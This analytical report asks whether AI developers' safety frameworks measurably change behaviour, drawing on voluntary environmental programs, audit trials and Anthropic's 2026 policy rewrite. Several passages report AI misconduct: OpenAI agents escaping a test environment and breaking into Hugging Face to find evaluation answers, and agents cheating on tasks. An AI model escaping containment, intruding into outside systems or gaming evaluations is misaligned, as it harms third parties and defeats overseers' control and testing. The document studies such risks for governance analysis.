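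Researchers could use these differences to compare strong frameworks with weak ones. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores twelve developers on 65 criteria, so researchers could test whether developers with higher scores behave better. With only twelve developers, the rank correlation would have to be about 0.5 to be significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test. Even a significant correlation might not show that frameworks improve behavior, because developers that are already careful may write stronger ones, which is another form of selection bias.

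### How few developers are too few

A permutation test can measure how strong the evidence from a small sample is. Suppose 6 of 12 developers adopt a framework, and every adopter then has a better safety record than every non-adopter. There are 924 ways to choose 6 developers out of 12, and only one of them selects the six with the best records. If adoption made no difference, the chance of this result would therefore be 1 in 924.

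| Developers | Adopters | Ways to choose the adopters | Smallest possible one-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6 | 924 | 0.001 |
| 20 | 12 | 125,970 | 0.000008 |
| 7 | 6 | 7 | 0.14 |
| 12 | 12 | 1 | No comparison |

With six adopters and six non-adopters, there are 36 ways to pair an adopter with a non-adopter, and a standard rank test still gives a statistically significant result if the non-adopter does better in up to seven of those pairs. But if six of seven developers adopt, the one that did not has a 1 in 7 chance of having the worst record even if adoption has no effect. That chance is too high for any difference, however large, to be statistically significant.

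Adding minor developers, as in the second row, solves this problem but makes the groups less alike, and a tiny p-value doesn't correct for that. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on promises they had made to the US government. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, had the six highest scores. Chance would produce that result only once in 8,008 times, so it doesn't explain the difference. Selection could explain it, because the forum's members build frontier models, while some of the other companies largely do not develop models and had less reason to do what the commitments asked.

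### Records from before adoption

Difference-in-differences also requires data on how developers behaved before they adopted a framework. For Responsible Care, the Toxics Release Inventory supplied such data from 1987, two years before the program began. The equivalent AI laws came too late to do this. California's SB 53, which requires large developers to report serious incidents, took effect in January 2026, more than two years after the first framework, and New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027.

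Researchers can run an AI model from 2023 on a test written in 2026, if the developer has published the model's weights or still offers access to it, whereas they can't go back and measure what a factory released in 1988. Retesting old models is probably the best way to get data from before a framework was adopted. However, an old model that can barely do a task is hard to compare with a new one that does it easily, and the developer may have changed the safeguards around the old model since its release.

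Researchers could combine such data with the order in which developers adopted frameworks. Between September 2023 and December 2025, some developers had a framework while others had not yet published theirs, so the later adopters could serve as a temporary comparison group. However, the later adopters may have been different kinds of companies from the early ones, as late joiners were in the 33/50 and Climate Challenge programs.

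### Models in place of plants

Comparing cases within one company avoids some of these problems. Vidovic and Khanna compared plants that had committed to 33/50 with other plants of the same company. A researcher could similarly compare models from the same developer, if the developer's framework treats them differently.

Many frameworks set capability thresholds and require stronger safeguards for models that cross them. Models just below and just above a threshold would have the same managers and nearly the same capabilities, so a jump in safety at the threshold would be good evidence that the framework had an effect.

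Outsiders can use this design only if they know where the threshold is. Zhu found that developers have repeatedly removed numbers from their thresholds. Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research once included the example of doubling the 2020–2024 pace, but a later version refers only to a substantial acceleration from historical rates. Developers also usually judge for themselves whether a model has crossed a threshold, so they could put a borderline model on whichever side suits them.

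Models from one developer also differ for reasons unrelated to its framework. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the security startup Gray Swan, reports how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Researchers would find it hard to detect a framework's effect of a few percentage points among differences this large unless they had many models to compare.

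### Rules that bind only members

When Responsible Care made audits compulsory, the change affected only its members, so researchers could compare them with other chemical companies before and after it. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice could allow a similar comparison between signatories and other developers. It requires signatories to assess their frameworks at least every twelve months and to send the EU's AI Office any update within five business days. But developers could read these rules before deciding whether to sign, whereas most chemical companies had joined Responsible Care long before anyone proposed audits. The developers that sign may therefore be those that find the rules easiest to follow.

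A developer's revisions to its own framework are also rule changes that apply to only one company. Zhu traced 306 material changes to existing commitments and found that 230 weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. If a commitment constrained a developer, the developer's conduct should get worse after the commitment is removed. Testing this would require dates for both the revision and the change in conduct, because a developer may delete a promise it has already stopped keeping.

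### Possible instruments

An instrumental variable has to shift adoption and affect safety in no other way. Here are the most obvious candidates:

| Instrument | Why it might affect adoption | How sound it is |
|---|---|---|
| A government's invitation to make a commitment | Invited companies have to accept or refuse in public | Weak, because governments do not invite companies at random and the invitation may act as a warning |
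| Membership in the Frontier Model Forum before the first framework | The forum helps members write frameworks | Weak, because members differed from other companies and also share safety research |
| Headquarters in a place with an AI disclosure law | The law pushes companies to publish | Weak, because the law can change conduct directly |
| Safety regulation of the parent company's other businesses | Experienced compliance staff make a framework cheaper to write | Slightly better, but the same staff may also improve the security of AI systems |
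| Revenue just above $500 million, the RAISE Act's threshold | The law requires a framework above that line | Sound in principle, but few developers are near the line and the law also requires incident reports |
| A lottery | Chance decides who gets help, an invitation or an inspection | Sound if the lottery affects safety only through adoption |

The Frontier Model Forum is the closest parallel to the chemical industry's trade association. It started about two months before the first framework appeared and five days after the White House announced the first commitments (Ee and O'Brien, *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*). Membership in the chemical association before Responsible Care began was a questionable instrument for participation in the program, because members were already dirtier than other firms. Forum members were probably already safer than other AI companies, so using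 forum membership as an instrument would make frameworks look more effective than they are.

Developers could agree to randomize parts of their frameworks, though nobody is likely to assign whole frameworks by lottery. Suppose six developers each release four models a year, and a lottery picks two of each developer's models for an extra outside inspection before release. There are six ways to choose two models out of four, so there are 6⁶, or 46,656, possible assignments across the six developers, which is enough for a permutation test. Researchers could compare the models that got the extra inspection with the same developer's other models. As in the Gujarat trial, they would learn the effect of a particular kind of inspection, but not the effect of having a framework.

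### Too few disasters to count

Frameworks are meant to prevent rare, serious events. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face to look for answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) describes the incident as a prominent case of cheating by AI.

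Suppose that without frameworks there would be 4 serious incidents per 100 developer-years (a developer-year is one developer observed for one year). Ten developers would then have 4 incidents in ten years on average, or 2 if frameworks halved the rate. But there would be a 24% chance of seeing 2 or fewer even if frameworks did nothing, and a 14% chance of seeing 4 or more even if they halved the rate.

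A study would need roughly 900 developer-years with frameworks and 900 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. With ten developers in each group, that would take 90 years. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran had 23,780 plant-years of data and still could not measure precisely how many accidents Responsible Care had prevented.

Test results are much more plentiful. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan's cheating test has 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times, which gives a fairly precise figure for each model. But the number of developers limits any comparison between those with frameworks and those without, however many times each test is run. Common failures may also have different causes from rare disasters.

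### Rivals, earlier practice and new laws

A framework can affect companies that have not adopted it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive says that when new recruits chose the company because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell that to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. A comparison with those rivals would then understate the framework's benefit, as with spillovers from the environmental programs.

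The spillover could also be harmful. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's strategy leads rivals to compete on safety but also to race harder toward superintelligence. If a framework helped one company and made its rivals more reckless, the same comparison would overstate the benefit. Mowshowitz also suspects that some recruits cite a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about what attracts talent.

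A developer may also promise what it already does or plans to do. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* show that knowing a promise came before the result does not rule this out. In February 2026 the company set a goal of finding ways around its own safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty program combined. It reached the goal in October, ahead of its January 2027 target. But when it set the goal, it already had a technical plan that it thought should work, and it might have carried out that plan without publishing a goal.

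The period since January 2026 is especially hard to use because new laws now require developers to have frameworks. If developers become more careful, the cause could be the frameworks or the laws. A study of voluntary adoption would do best to focus on September 2023 to December 2025, though some developers were already preparing for the laws by the end of that period.

### Data on promises, compliance and outcomes

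Existing data on AI developers mostly cover whether companies do what they promised, not whether the promises had any effect.

Wang and colleagues' study of the White House commitments is the most detailed example. Seven companies made the commitments in July 2023, eight more in September and Apple in July 2024. Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a program to detect insider threats. They gave a company a point for each indicator it met, judging by documents it had published by the end of 2024. Two scorers worked independently and agreed on 76% of the initial scores.

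Companies scored 53% on average, ranging from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. They did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The study gives the average for that commitment as both 17% and 22.9%, but only 17% fits the individual company scores.

These scores measure published evidence rather than conduct. A company that guards its weights well but keeps its methods secret gets no credit, though Wang and colleagues accept that some secrecy about security is reasonable. Conversely, 14 companies got full marks for labeling AI-generated images and audio, many of them because they make no models that generate either.

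The scores also don't show what the commitments changed. All 16 companies had reported their models' capabilities, but Wang and colleagues point out that the market rewards such reporting even without the commitments. The July 2023 group averaged 69% and the September group 45%, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fit the commitments better. When the commitments came out, Ee and O'Brien noted that the text did not specify how test results should affect the decision to release a model. A company could therefore run every test it had promised without changing the model or its release date.

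The study covers only companies that signed the agreement and has no scores from before July 2023. Researchers could fill these gaps by applying the 30 indicators to similar companies that did not sign and to archived documents from early 2023. They could then use difference-in-differences to estimate the agreement's effect on disclosure, which would be an advance even if they learned little about safety.

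Ratings of frameworks are a less direct measure of safety because they cover only what developers promise. They also go out of date whenever a developer revises its framework.

Gray Swan's tracker measures how models behave, so it could serve as outcome data. Its test of safeguards against biological weapons suits this better than its cheating test, because most frameworks cover such weapons. The chance that one attempt gets past the safeguards is 2.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. Gray Swan has run this test on 54 models and keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train on them. It also runs public competitions in which people attack models without knowing whose they are. This avoids a weakness of the ski resort scorecard, whose graders could have known which resorts had signed the charter. But tests of released models don't measure how well a developer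 guards its weights or handles models it has not released.

Governments also test models. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute gave five frontier models cybersecurity tasks and all five cheated. Because every model got the same yes-or-no result, researchers would need to know how often each one cheated to distinguish good developers from bad ones.

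Incident reports would be the most direct outcome data. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident, and the RAISE Act will give them 72 hours. The reports will help researchers only if the states publish them by developer. Even if they do, a company that monitors its models closely will find more incidents, just as chemical companies that looked harder for toxic releases may have reported more of them. Both laws also require large developers to have a framework, so the reports will not include any comparable company without one. The reports will be more useful for studying later changes, such as a new audit requirement that applies to some developers before others.

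### The nearest attempt at a causal estimate

Zhu's study comes closest to a causal test, but it concerns what makes developers disclose changes to their frameworks and does not estimate the frameworks' effects. Zhu collected every public version of twelve developers' frameworks that could be found and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions. For eight of these revisions, the developer had published an account of the changes. These accounts did not clearly identify 252 of the 392 material changes (64%). Under a looser standard, where mentioning the general kind of commitment that changed was enough, they missed 30%.

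Zhu then tested whether the form of the account mattered. Three of the eight accounts were written as prose and five as lists of changes. The prose accounts left 70% of changes unclear, and the lists left 61%. Because there are only 56 ways to choose three revisions out of eight, Zhu could run an exact permutation test, which gave a p-value of 0.13. When each revision counts equally, regardless of how many changes it contains, ten of the 56 choices produce a gap at least as large as the real one, which gives a p-value of 0.18.

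The other comparison concerns SB 53, which requires developers to justify material changes. The share of unclear changes was 60% in the three revisions before the law took effect and 67% in the five after it. Zhu says there are too few revisions to support a causal claim. The two groups also contain different companies, and only Anthropic and Google DeepMind have revisions in both. Anthropic's share rose from 56% to 67%, while DeepMind's fell from 75% to 48%. An estimate with company fixed effects would depend entirely on those two companies.

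Nobody besides Zhu coded the changes independently. Claude models did much of the first coding and all the reliability checks, and their maker, Anthropic, is one of the developers in the study.

### Why Anthropic delayed a training run

Researchers can still study single decisions when there are too few developers for statistical analysis. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to secure the model's weights better and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what its developers intend. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

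The company took other costly steps. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from improving its models' capabilities to safety work. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that it also paused the general release of new frontier models.

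Anthropic's safety framework caused the delay only if pretraining would have started in November without it. The company's public statements suggest that the framework was not the cause. The passage about the delay, quoted in full in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, does not mention the framework. It says that Anthropic had "recently decided" to require a higher standard, which sounds more like a new decision than an existing rule. Elsewhere in the essay, "this framework" refers to the legislation Amodei is proposing, and the company's actions are described as first steps toward following it. He hopes to formalize those steps over time, so the practice seems to have come before the rule. Zhu reports that when Anthropic issued version 3.0 of its framework in 2026, it explained at length why it was loosening commitments to act alone. That makes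 it less likely that the framework forced the company to slow down unilaterally.

There are several other possible explanations:

- Amodei had changed his mind. In Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, he wrote that the previous few months had convinced him AI companies must slow down, partly because progress had sped up so much since the summer.
- Employees were worried. In July, 1,386 people at frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support ways of controlling the pace of AI development. It did not ask any company to slow down alone.
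- Anthropic wanted to influence legislation. Lotz reports growing calls for new restrictions in Washington, and a company that proposes to slow the industry by law is more persuasive if it has slowed down itself.
- The company was thinking of investors. It had gone public less than two weeks earlier, and its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. But the rise does not show that Anthropic expected it.
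- The delay fit the schedule. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and needed its computers for the later stages of their training.

The less the delay hurt Anthropic, the less need there is for a binding rule to explain it. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, since Anthropic's other research continues. Both could be right, because a delay can hurt a company's competitive position without much affecting when dangerous AI arrives.

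The following evidence would make a convincing case that the framework caused the delay:

- A version of the framework from before the decision that made pretraining conditional on a certain level of security or alignment. Researchers would need an archived copy, because Zhu found nine cases in which developers had changed a document without giving it a new version label.
- Test results or a security review showing that Anthropic did not meet the condition in the fall of 2026.
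- Signs that the training run was otherwise ready, such as reserved computing time and a planned start date in November.
- Internal records in which people cite the condition as the reason to wait.
- A start date that depends on the condition, so that pretraining begins when Anthropic meets it, even if that is later than January.

The internal records would matter most, especially if they showed that some executives wanted to start on time but gave way because of the rule. If they showed instead that Amodei chose to wait and staff then looked for a suitable rule, the framework would not have been the cause. Outsiders cannot see such records, but Anthropic has given some independent evaluators access similar to employees', and those evaluators might be able to check them.

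The framework could also have contributed to the decision without containing any rule about pretraining, by leading Anthropic to build up the tests and security reviews that showed management where the company fell short. Documents about the decision would not be enough to show this, because researchers would also need to know what Anthropic would have tested without a framework.

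## What the findings predict for AI safety frameworks

There is no direct estimate of the effects of AI safety frameworks, so any forecast has to start from similar programs. The results of voluntary environmental programs suggest that the frameworks will achieve little. How far that applies depends on how much AI developers differ from the chemical companies, utilities and ski resorts in those programs.

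### The case against relying on frameworks

The environmental programs that achieved least mostly had no penalties, asked for procedures instead of results, let members choose their own targets and gave outsiders no way to check. AI safety frameworks have similar weaknesses.

No association can expel a developer for breaking its framework, and until recently few laws let regulators punish a developer for doing so. Anthropic promises a yearly outside review of whether it follows its framework, but its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) limits that review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Responsible Care's auditors also checked procedures, and the typical plant's emissions did not measurably fall. Developers also set their own thresholds and judge whether their models have reached them, and no public register shows how well they guard their model weights.

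If the pattern holds, developers will keep the promises that require little sacrifice and revise the others. A framework could do harm if regulators relax because of it, as they may have done with 33/50, or if managers treat publishing it as a substitute for carrying it out.

### Whether the comparison holds

Some of the ways AI developers differ from the companies in these studies are reasons to expect developers to be careful with or without a framework. Those differences do not make frameworks more effective.

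Close scrutiny should make AI safety frameworks somewhat more effective. Only about a dozen developers have frameworks, and journalists, researchers and governments follow them closely, while 33/50 had far more participants and attracted much less attention. Scrutiny may help, since the early joiners of 33/50, which included many of the largest polluters, seem to have cut their releases more than the late ones. But the banks in the Net-Zero Banking Alliance were also large and well known, and their pledge had no measurable effect. Scrutiny should mainly improve conduct that outsiders can see, because they can test a released model much more easily than they can inspect a company's security.

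Each developer also writes its own framework, so a broken promise damages its own reputation more than the industry's. That should reduce the free riding that occurred in Responsible Care. But a company that writes its own promises can choose easy ones and change them without asking anyone, which probably cancels out the advantage. Utilities in Climate Challenge also chose their own pledges, with no significant effect while the program ran.

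Employees are a better reason for optimism. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) pointed out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that technology workers had already shown they care a great deal about the social effects of what they build. Anthropic's policy gives its staff some ways to act on that concern, such as promising most of them access to unredacted risk reports and letting staff report violations anonymously. A written rule can help an employee win an argument with a manager, which would make frameworks more effective, but it adds nothing if the employee would have won anyway.

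Some AI failures would also hurt the developer. Responsible Care may have reduced accidents, which hurt its members, although it did not reduce pollution, which mostly hurt other people. Frameworks might therefore do more to prevent the theft of model weights, or damage by AI agents to a developer's own systems, than to prevent harm to others. But the worst disasters that frameworks cover would mostly harm others, and Askell and colleagues note that a company may give such disasters too little weight because it cannot lose more than it owns. For example, if a company worth $500 billion faces a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $5 trillion in damage, the expected cost to the world is $5 billion, but the company's expected loss is at most $500 million. A $1 billion safeguard that removes the risk would be worth its cost to the world but not to the company.

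Most of the environmental studies cover the 1990s, but their age is not a strong reason to discount them, because later research on Responsible Care's audits and on bank lending was no more encouraging. The faster pace of AI lowers the expected effect, since a rule may change before it has had time to work. Any benefit from Responsible Care's audits took about five years to appear, while Anthropic has issued several versions of its framework in a single year.

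Overall, these differences justify somewhat more optimism than the average environmental program does. The most likely result is a small improvement, mostly in conduct that outsiders can see and in preventing failures that would hurt the developer. The record gives little reason to expect a framework to stop a developer from doing something dangerous but very profitable.

### Earlier comparisons

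Researchers have compared AI with other industries since before the first framework existed. Askell and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI at the time, used game theory to ask when competing developers would all invest enough in safety. A developer does better by keeping strict safeguards if

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*

where *p* is the chance that its rival keeps strict safeguards too. The letters *a* to *d* are what each outcome is worth to the developer. Here is an invented example:

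| | Rival keeps strict safeguards | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer keeps strict safeguards** | *a* = 10 | *b* = 0 |
| **Developer cuts corners** | *c* = 8 | *d* = 4 |

The developer should keep its safeguards if it thinks its rival has a better than two-in-three chance of doing the same. A penalty of 2 for cutting corners lowers *c* to 6 and *d* to 2, so a chance above one in three is enough. But if the race is so close that a developer gains 12 by cutting corners while its rival keeps its safeguards, then without a penalty, strict safeguards would not be the better choice however much the developer trusted its rival.

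One reason to be more pessimistic about AI than about chemicals is that an AI developer that waits for better safeguards could lose its lead, whereas a chemical company that spent money on pollution control lost some profit. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that being first may matter less than their analysis assumes. They also argue that drug companies, which gain by being early too, do not race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and the market make them bear more of the cost of unsafe products.

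*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) concluded that self-regulation is an important first step but probably not enough. It suggested giving a supervisory authority power to punish violations, and perhaps requiring licenses for the riskiest AI, as governments do in aviation, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. It also said voluntary standards could help prepare for regulation by building up expertise and organizations that can test models.

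The most favorable comparison is in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, where Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) studied aviation and nuclear power. They consider industry groups to have been key to improving safety in both industries, and they made five recommendations for AI industry groups and two for national regulators. Because both cases are successes, they can show how a voluntary program might work but not how often such programs do. Studying only failures, such as Responsible Care and Sustainable Slopes, would not show that either.

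### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

The best precedent for a successful framework is probably the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which US reactor operators founded in 1979 after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Its inspection teams, which include staff from other operators, visit each plant about every two years and grade it. The operators' chief executives learn one another's grades, so an operator with a low grade can lose the respect of its peers. It may also pay more for insurance, because the industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums.

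The Nuclear Regulatory Commission backs the institute with the power to fine an operator or shut down its reactor. Askell and colleagues say the institute is generally considered more successful than Responsible Care, and suggest that the regulator's power to monitor and punish may explain the difference. They cite King and Lenox, who proposed much the same explanation in 2000, so their suggestion does not independently confirm it.

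The evidence that the institute succeeded is also weaker than the evidence that Responsible Care failed. Every company that operates a commercial reactor in the United States is a member, so there are no non-members to compare them with. Reactors became safer after 1979, but the regulator also tightened its rules after the same accident, and operators gained experience. The institute should therefore not be credited with the whole improvement, just as 33/50 should not be credited with the whole fall in toxic releases.

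Researchers could learn more from the timing of inspections. If inspectors visit on a fixed schedule, a plant's problems should decrease around each visit relative to problems at plants that are not due for one. This comparison would estimate the effect of an inspection, but not of the insurance or the threat of regulation.

Even if the institute did make reactors safer, AI developers might find its approach hard to copy. When it began, most US utilities sold electricity in their own territories at regulated prices, so a careful operator had little risk of losing customers to a careless one. AI developers compete for the same customers and staff. Insurance may also be harder to arrange. Askell and colleagues warn that the damage from an AI disaster could exceed what any company or insurer could pay. AI developers still share one of the nuclear industry's motives, because a disaster at one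 company could bring harsh rules for all of them.

### Who audits AI developers

Outside evaluators recently began working inside two leading developers. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave a team from METR employee-like access in October 2026. A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organizations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

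The trial in Gujarat suggests that auditors become more honest when the company under audit does not choose or pay them. Anthropic chooses and pays its evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the work over five years, and that Accenture is already the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better but does not exist yet. However, developers could set up a common fund themselves.

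A developer that chooses its evaluator has influence over it, even without paying it. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. He also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies. These are serious conflicts by the standards of financial auditing. But METR can embarrass Anthropic by publishing an unfavorable report. Early reviewers in Responsible Care could not do this, because the company under review owned the report.

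The new evaluators also examine more useful things than Responsible Care's auditors did. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to undermine the company's control over them or their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to find out how well OpenAI's own tests detect behavior such as deception. The project resembles the repeat measurements in Gujarat because it checks the developer's measurements as well as its procedures.

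However, these projects are short and cover only agreed topics. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes them but says they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. A company that decides where evaluators may look can keep them away from its worst problems. Plants in Gujarat had less control over their audits because the regulator required auditors to measure particular pollutants.

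*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto publications by the evaluator METR, but *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic can require METR to remove some sensitive findings.

Anthropic soon used that power. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. That reason is plausible, but readers can't check METR's conclusions without the missing evidence.

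Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had less access for their earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review but removed nothing from it. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of an evaluator's independence, because a company has little to redact when the evaluator has seen little.

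Even limited access can reveal something the public would not otherwise learn. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version of the same report, Anthropic said it was plausible that the speedup exceeded two, and METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

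Evaluators still have no power to stop a release. METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic report on the risks of automated research and expected the company to revise the public version afterward. The revision would improve the report, though not necessarily the company's conduct. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions.

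*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes the state's law as the first in any state to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. A legal requirement prevents a developer from dismissing its auditor and doing without one. But Gujarat's audits were also compulsory when auditors were inventing pollution readings. The Illinois audits could fail in the same way if developers choose and pay their auditors and nobody rechecks the work.

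### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the first AI safety framework, shows that a company can drop a promise that carries no penalty once keeping it becomes expensive. The 2023 version committed Anthropic to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced it with a version without that commitment.

The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Some of the most demanding safeguards, such as protecting model weights from well-resourced attackers, are now recommendations for the industry. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It also publishes a list of safety goals, which it describes as public but "not hard commitments".

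Anthropic (2026) gives several reasons for the change. Its capability thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but that did not prove they were dangerous. Governments acted more slowly than it had hoped. Some of the strictest safeguards may be impossible for one company to implement alone, and Anthropic cites a RAND report that calls the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible". Anthropic also argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace.

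These arguments may all be correct, but Anthropic's rewrite still fits the findings on voluntary environmental programs. Anthropic kept its earlier standard for biological and chemical weapons, which it says it could meet at reasonable cost, and gave up the stricter commitments before they could require it to stop.

Smaller signs of the same tendency appeared earlier. In 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months. In May 2025, the month it activated its stronger safeguards, it narrowed its security standard to exclude threats from all sophisticated insiders, rather than only from highly sophisticated ones working for a state. The delay in testing posed little risk, and Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing it, but in both cases the company made its rule easier to meet.

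Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, think dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. The original policy let it loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, and the second version let it do so if a rival was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. On balance, they prefer an honest policy to one the company would not follow. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, puts more emphasis on the damage to trust when a company goes back on its commitments.

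Williams and Freund also point out that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Polluters in Gujarat had a similar incentive to hide high readings. Removing the penalty may make a developer more candid, but the Gujarat trial suggests that keeping the penalty and having someone independent do the measuring could also work.

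The new policy requires outside review only if a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version is significantly redacted. Anthropic itself decides whether a model counts as highly capable. In April 2026, Anthropic also gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, the power to request a review and approve the reviewers. This change is useful because the executives who want to release a model are no longer the only ones who can call for a review.

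Anthropic says its old policy pushed employees to build filters against biological and chemical weapons, and it hopes its public goals will have a similar effect. By early April it had achieved two of the goals, launching some security research projects and writing an internal report. Both were activities, which are easier to complete than a measurable improvement in safety. Results on harder goals will be better evidence of whether public goals work, especially if Anthropic keeps those goals when they threaten to delay a product.

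Anthropic delayed a training run in November 2026, nine months after dropping its promise to pause, so it evidently didn't need that promise to slow down. This counts against the fear that Anthropic would never stop without a binding rule, but it suggests that the text of a framework matters less than what the company's leaders currently believe.

### Effects on rivals and on laws

Frameworks could have large benefits that no comparison between developers would detect. Anthropic says its policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones within months. In the new version, Anthropic also promises a significant effort to match any rival's safeguard that works much better than its own and costs no more to implement. If every developer did this, they could all become safer without any difference appearing between them.

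There is stronger evidence that safety frameworks have spread among AI companies than that safer practices have. Anthropic says that some other companies have also built filters against biological weapons, but possibly because their models had become dangerous rather than because Anthropic had a framework. Imitation can also weaken standards, which is why Williams and Freund worry about the 2026 rewrite.

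Frameworks have probably influenced legislation. Williams and Freund write that frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, and Anthropic makes a similar claim. This could be their most important effect, because a law can bind developers that would not have volunteered. But a law that only requires developers to publish and follow frameworks still lets them write weak ones.

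Voluntary programs can also delay laws, and many companies that joined environmental programs hoped they would. As a rough illustration, suppose frameworks reduce the yearly risk of a disaster by 10%, a strict law would reduce it by 50%, and without frameworks the law would arrive in four years. Over those four years, frameworks would prevent a total of 40% of one year's original risk. If they delayed the law by a year, the risk in that year would be 90% of the original instead of 50%, which would cancel the benefit. If they brought the law forward by a year instead, the benefit would double.

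It is not clear which of these has happened. Frameworks did not prevent legislation in California. Anthropic says that discussion of AI safety has yet to gain meaningful traction at the federal level, and attributes this to a political shift toward competitiveness and growth. Frameworks may also have made a federal law seem less urgent, but there is no direct evidence of this.
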